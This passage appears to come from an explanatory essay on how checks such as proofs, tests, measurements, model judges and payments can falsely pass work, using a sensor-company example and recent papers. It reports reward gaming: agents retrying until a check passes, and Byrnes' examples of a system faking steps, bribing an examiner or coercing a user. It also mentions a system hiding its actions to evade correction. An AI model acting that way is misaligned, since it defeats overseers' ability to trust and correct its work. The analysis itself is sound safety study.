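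| Proof | The rules of logic, as the kernel applies them | The formal statement is weaker than the intended one | The checker reaches a limit or lacks a feature the proof needs | Minutes to hours to check, often far longer to write | It can choose the statement or search for a bug in the kernel | Everything outside the statement |
| Measurement | The object and the instrument | Poor calibration, or an unusually good specimen | Poor calibration, or an unusually bad specimen | A few dollars to millions; hours to months | It can choose the specimen and which readings to report | Other specimens, conditions and years |
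| Forecast outcome | Later events | Good luck, or a leaked answer in a backtest | Bad luck | Little money; days to years | Its forecast can change what people do | Other kinds of question and longer horizons |
| Payment | The buyer | The buyer can't judge the quality, or the money is the seller's own | Buyers never see the product, or can't tell that it is good | The cost of making and selling it; days to months | It can persuade, discount or pose as a buyer | Later use, and harm to other people |

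No check in the table is best in every column. A proof has the lowest risk of a false pass, but only for the statement it proves. A payment reflects what a buyer wants, which no other check measures directly, but sellers can influence payments in many ways.

Because of the delays, the greenhouse sensor company gets its results in an awkward order. It can test the software overnight and measure a board within weeks. It will know after six months whether 500 growers have paid, but it won't know for two years whether the coin cell lasts.

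A current meter can fill part of that gap, because a quick check can often refute a claim that only a slow one can confirm. A reading of 60 microamperes instead of 10 would rule out a two-year life, while a reading of 10 would leave the claim unconfirmed.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the company thinks a design is as likely to be good as bad. It then runs a check that good designs pass 95% of the time and bad ones pass 20% of the time. If the design passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is good:

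P(good | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83

The calculation is easier with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the design is good by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so even odds become 4.75 to 1. If the company had initially thought the design only 20% likely to be good, a pass would raise this to 54%. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.80, or one sixteenth, which would lower a 50% probability to about 6%.

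To make a pass more trustworthy, the company should first reduce false passes. If bad designs passed 10% of the time instead of 20%, a pass would raise the probability that a design is good from 50% to 90%. If good designs passed every time instead of 95% of the time, the probability after a pass would stay at about 83%.

The company can estimate these rates only from work whose quality it already knows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) does this with a small trial on tasks with known answers. It warns against pooling results across tasks, because a model judge's accuracy can depend on the task's difficulty. A judge with a low average rate of false passes may still have a high rate on the hardest tasks.

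### A second check on the same specification

If the company adds a second, independent check with the same error rates, a design that passes both will have a 96% chance of being good:

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.96

Suppose that both checks come from a specification that omits a requirement. Of every 100 bad designs, 20 pass the first check, and 15 of those are bad only because they break the missing requirement. The second check doesn't test for it either, so those 15 pass again, while nearly all of the other five fail. Passing the second check therefore raises the company's confidence only from 83% to 86%. The company would probably learn more by lending the sensor to a grower for a week.

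The joint-failure model describes the same effect for a producer and a reviewer, and experiments have found it among checkers and among programs. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues on 224 programming problems, in which combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

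Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose a third of wrong answers are persuasive, and a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 80% of persuasive wrong ones and no other wrong ones. With a majority of three verdicts, it accepts 99.3% of right answers and 89.6% of persuasive wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 78.1% to 76.9%.

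Iyengar proves exactly when this happens. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one verdict accepts right and wrong answers, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k verdicts. The extra verdicts make a pass less trustworthy if:

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In the example, the left side is 1.12 and the right side is 1.045. Real model judges met the condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions, so a team would have to measure its own judge to know whether repeated verdicts help.

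### Two hundred tries

Suppose a wrong candidate passes a check only 1% of the time. If an agent tries 200 wrong candidates, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This assumes that the candidates pass or fail independently. Small variations on one design tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the probability. The probability may rise if an agent sees each result and revises its next candidate to suit the check.

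How much a pass then misleads depends on how common right candidates are. Suppose the agent tries N candidates and submits one at random from those that pass. Iyengar shows that the probability of submitting a right one is:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s is the probability that a candidate passes, and a is the probability that it passes and is right. With more tries the second factor approaches 1, so the result can't exceed a/s, the share of passing candidates that are right.

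Suppose a check passes 95% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where 30% of candidates are correct, about 98% of the candidates that pass are correct. That share falls to about 9% on a hard task, where one candidate in 1,000 is correct. A single try at the hard task would almost certainly fail the check, and the company would learn that the agent probably couldn't do the task. After 200 tries, there is an 89% chance that at least one candidate passes, but any that passes is probably wrong.

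Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern with programs and unit tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. When the researchers counted a penalty for each false pass, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how the share of false passes grows. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one. Human experts and two model judges then re-examined samples of the accepted solutions:

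| Attempts needed | False passes found by human experts | Found by DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Found by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The model judges found the same trend but far fewer of the false passes. Rao and colleagues blame lucky guesses, in which a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The extra attempts added solutions to harder problems, where the checker's passes were less trustworthy, but did not make any one solution worse.

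More attempts also failed to produce better training data. Rao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on solutions selected from 16 attempts per problem, which gave it three times as many training examples as selecting from two attempts. But its average score on five mathematics tests was 20.7, compared with 21.7 for two attempts. False passes may explain only part of the lower score, because the researchers also expect a model to learn less reliably from solutions it would rarely produce itself.

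The selection effect is strongest for checks that are easy to repeat, because agents use them most. An agent can run a test suite 200 times in an afternoon, but the company will not build 200 boards or wait through 200 pairs of winters. A laboratory check that passes 5% of bad designs has five times the false-pass rate of the software check in the example, but if the company uses it on only two bad designs, the chance of at least one false pass is about 10%, compared with 87% for the software check.

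Proof checking is the main exception. It takes little compute, but an invalid proof almost never passes, so an agent can safely try millions of candidates unless it finds a bug in the proof checker's kernel.

### Held-back tests and fresh samples

A company can counter the selection effect by keeping some tests hidden from the agent until it has finished. Suppose that wrong candidates also pass the hidden tests 1% of the time, independently of the visible ones. The chance that at least one of 200 wrong candidates passes both sets is then about 2%, compared with 87% for the visible tests alone. The hidden tests lose this advantage if the agent sees their results and tries again, because it can then select candidates that pass them too. They also can't reveal a requirement that is missing from the specification on which both sets are based.

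Hidden tests exposed the gap that *SpecBench* measured in large programs. Li and colleagues used a held-back set to find a different fault while training a model to judge solutions in mathematics, code and logic. They had accidentally taken all the right solutions from a model that wrote long answers and all the wrong ones from a model that wrote short answers, so the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising, but its accuracy stopped improving on the held-back set, where long answers were no more likely to be right. Reading the judge's reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because it still looked like careful mathematics. Accuracy began to rise again once the researchers balanced the training data.

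*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system that detected such a gap itself. A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of another model's training for several weeks without human help. Its candidates reached record development scores, but an external score did not move. The system then began to treat a very high development score as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. This is only one case, and the system could detect the gap only because it had an external score for comparison.

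For measurements, the equivalent of a hidden test is a fresh sample. Suppose 20 versions of the sensor board all draw exactly 20 microamperes, and the meter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 microamperes. The lowest of the 20 readings will typically be about 16.3, so one version will look almost a fifth better than it is. New readings of that version will average 20. For forecasts, the fresh sample is a new set of questions, and for sales it is customers who were not part of the trial used to choose the product.

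### A ranking of signals

Chen and colleagues also rank the signals that self-improving systems learn from. Proof checkers come first, followed by running code, model judges, and then the system's own confidence or consistency. Systems with stronger signals generally improved more, though the survey describes this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The more reliable signals also cover fewer tasks. A model judge can score any output, including a poem, which a proof checker cannot assess.

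One experiment in the survey compares a system's own criticism with an outside check more directly. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to restart their progress. Chen and colleagues add that nobody knows how little outside information a system needs to keep improving.

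Both the ranking and the table list proofs and running code as the most reliable checks within their limits. But the ranking doesn't include physical measurement, forecast outcomes or payment, so it can't show whether a system should learn from those.

### Learning from profit and exam results

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that systems should learn mainly from such signals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. At present the reward often comes from a person who judges an answer before anyone has tried it, which Silver and Sutton argue limits the system to ideas that the person can recognise as good. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which are based on the consequences of an action, such as profit, exam results or energy use. People can still supply these rewards. For example, someone who eats a cake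 can report whether it was good, while an expert who has only read the recipe can only predict how it will taste.

A single number such as profit would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so they propose a reward that combines several signals to suit the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction.

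The table supports their preference for consequences over predictions, but their examples vary in quality. One is online "likes", which cost nothing to give. Another is a material's strength in a simulator, which is calculated rather than measured.

Using any check as a reward also selects strongly for whatever passes it, because training reinforces those outputs over an enormous number of attempts. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which generated a hundred million proofs with a proof checker. That was fairly safe because an invalid proof so rarely passes, but a step counter is much easier to fool.

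Steven Byrnes makes this objection in detail in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful systems will probably learn from experience but rejects the plan for controlling them. A system rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, and one rewarded for the user's satisfaction could force the user to report it. In each case the recorded number would be real, but the system would have influenced it without doing what the user wanted.

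Byrnes does not think adjusting the combination of signals solves the problem. If every available combination rewards something dangerous, a better way of choosing among them still leads to a dangerous one.

Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They expect people to notice signs of harm and correct the reward, much as a manager changes a target that employees have learned to game. They add that real experiments take time, which may slow the system's progress. Byrnes agrees that such correction works today, but he expects it to fail once a system can predict the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

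They therefore disagree mainly about whether people will still be able to correct a very capable system. Neither the table nor the survey can settle that, but the table supports Byrnes's narrower point that a system can influence measurements and payments without doing the work they are meant to check. This is less dangerous when a company uses a check once, on finished work, than when it trains a system on the check's results.

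*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, accepts that measurements and program runs can reveal errors but argues that people also learn from each other through language. The sensor company learns from a refund only that a grower wanted her money back. If she also writes that condensation made the display unreadable, the company learns what to fix.

### Can a fixed judge be an outside signal?

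Li and colleagues allow a model judge to count as an external signal in their information argument if the judge never changes. Similarly, a grader who makes mistakes may still be useful if her standards are fixed, but her students have little reason to improve if she relaxes those standards whenever they do badly.

There is some evidence that training can tolerate a lot of noise in a fixed judge's verdicts. In one study, a model judge scored 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, 16 times each. It gave identical verdicts on every requirement for only 24% of the responses, but training with it still worked well, including on new kinds of task. The study's explanation is that random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while errors in a consistent direction add up.

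Freezing a judge stops its standards from drifting but also preserves its biases. If Li and colleagues had frozen the judge that scored long answers higher, it would have kept doing so. A frozen copy of the system would make many of the same errors as the system itself. Li and colleagues leave open how a judge's errors spread through repeated training.

In the table, a fixed judge would have a low cost and a wide range of tasks. But the system writes everything the judge reads, so it has many ways to influence the verdict. False passes would usually be persuasive wrong answers. The survey likewise ranks model judges below running code but above a system's own confidence. A fixed judge can therefore be a useful outside signal in Li and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't replace any of the checks in the table.

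### Who decides the specification?

Ghanem argues that no machine check can close the requirement gap, which is the difference between the written specification and what people need, because each check only compares the work with a stated property. If the sensor's specification never mentions condensation, a design can pass every test even if condensation makes its display unreadable.

His point is about authority, since a requirement belongs to the people or organisation the system is for. An agent might predict very accurately what growers want, but if the company disagrees, the decision is still the company's. He does not assume that people write good specifications, nor does he argue that they must approve every action. He cites a 2025 security competition in which automated systems, with no human help allowed, found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted repairs for 68%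 of those they found.

The table mostly supports him, since each check leaves something untested and somebody has to decide whether that matters. The survey reaches a similar conclusion, because its ranking takes the goal as given. Chen and colleagues call one resulting failure *frame lock-in*, in which a system has reliable signals and keeps improving at something no longer worth doing.

Sales can still help the company find mistakes in its specification. Buyers don't have to follow it, so if growers refuse a sensor that meets every technical requirement, the specification may be missing a requirement. The company then has to find out what is missing and decide whether to add it. Even a specification that satisfied every buyer could be wrong for other people, such as the neighbour with the garage door.

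A person who reviews the specification may not be independent of the system either. Ghanem points out that someone who reads a machine's verdict first tends to adopt its assumptions. He recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before reading the machine's. For the sensor, the company could ask growers what they need before showing them the agent's list of requirements.
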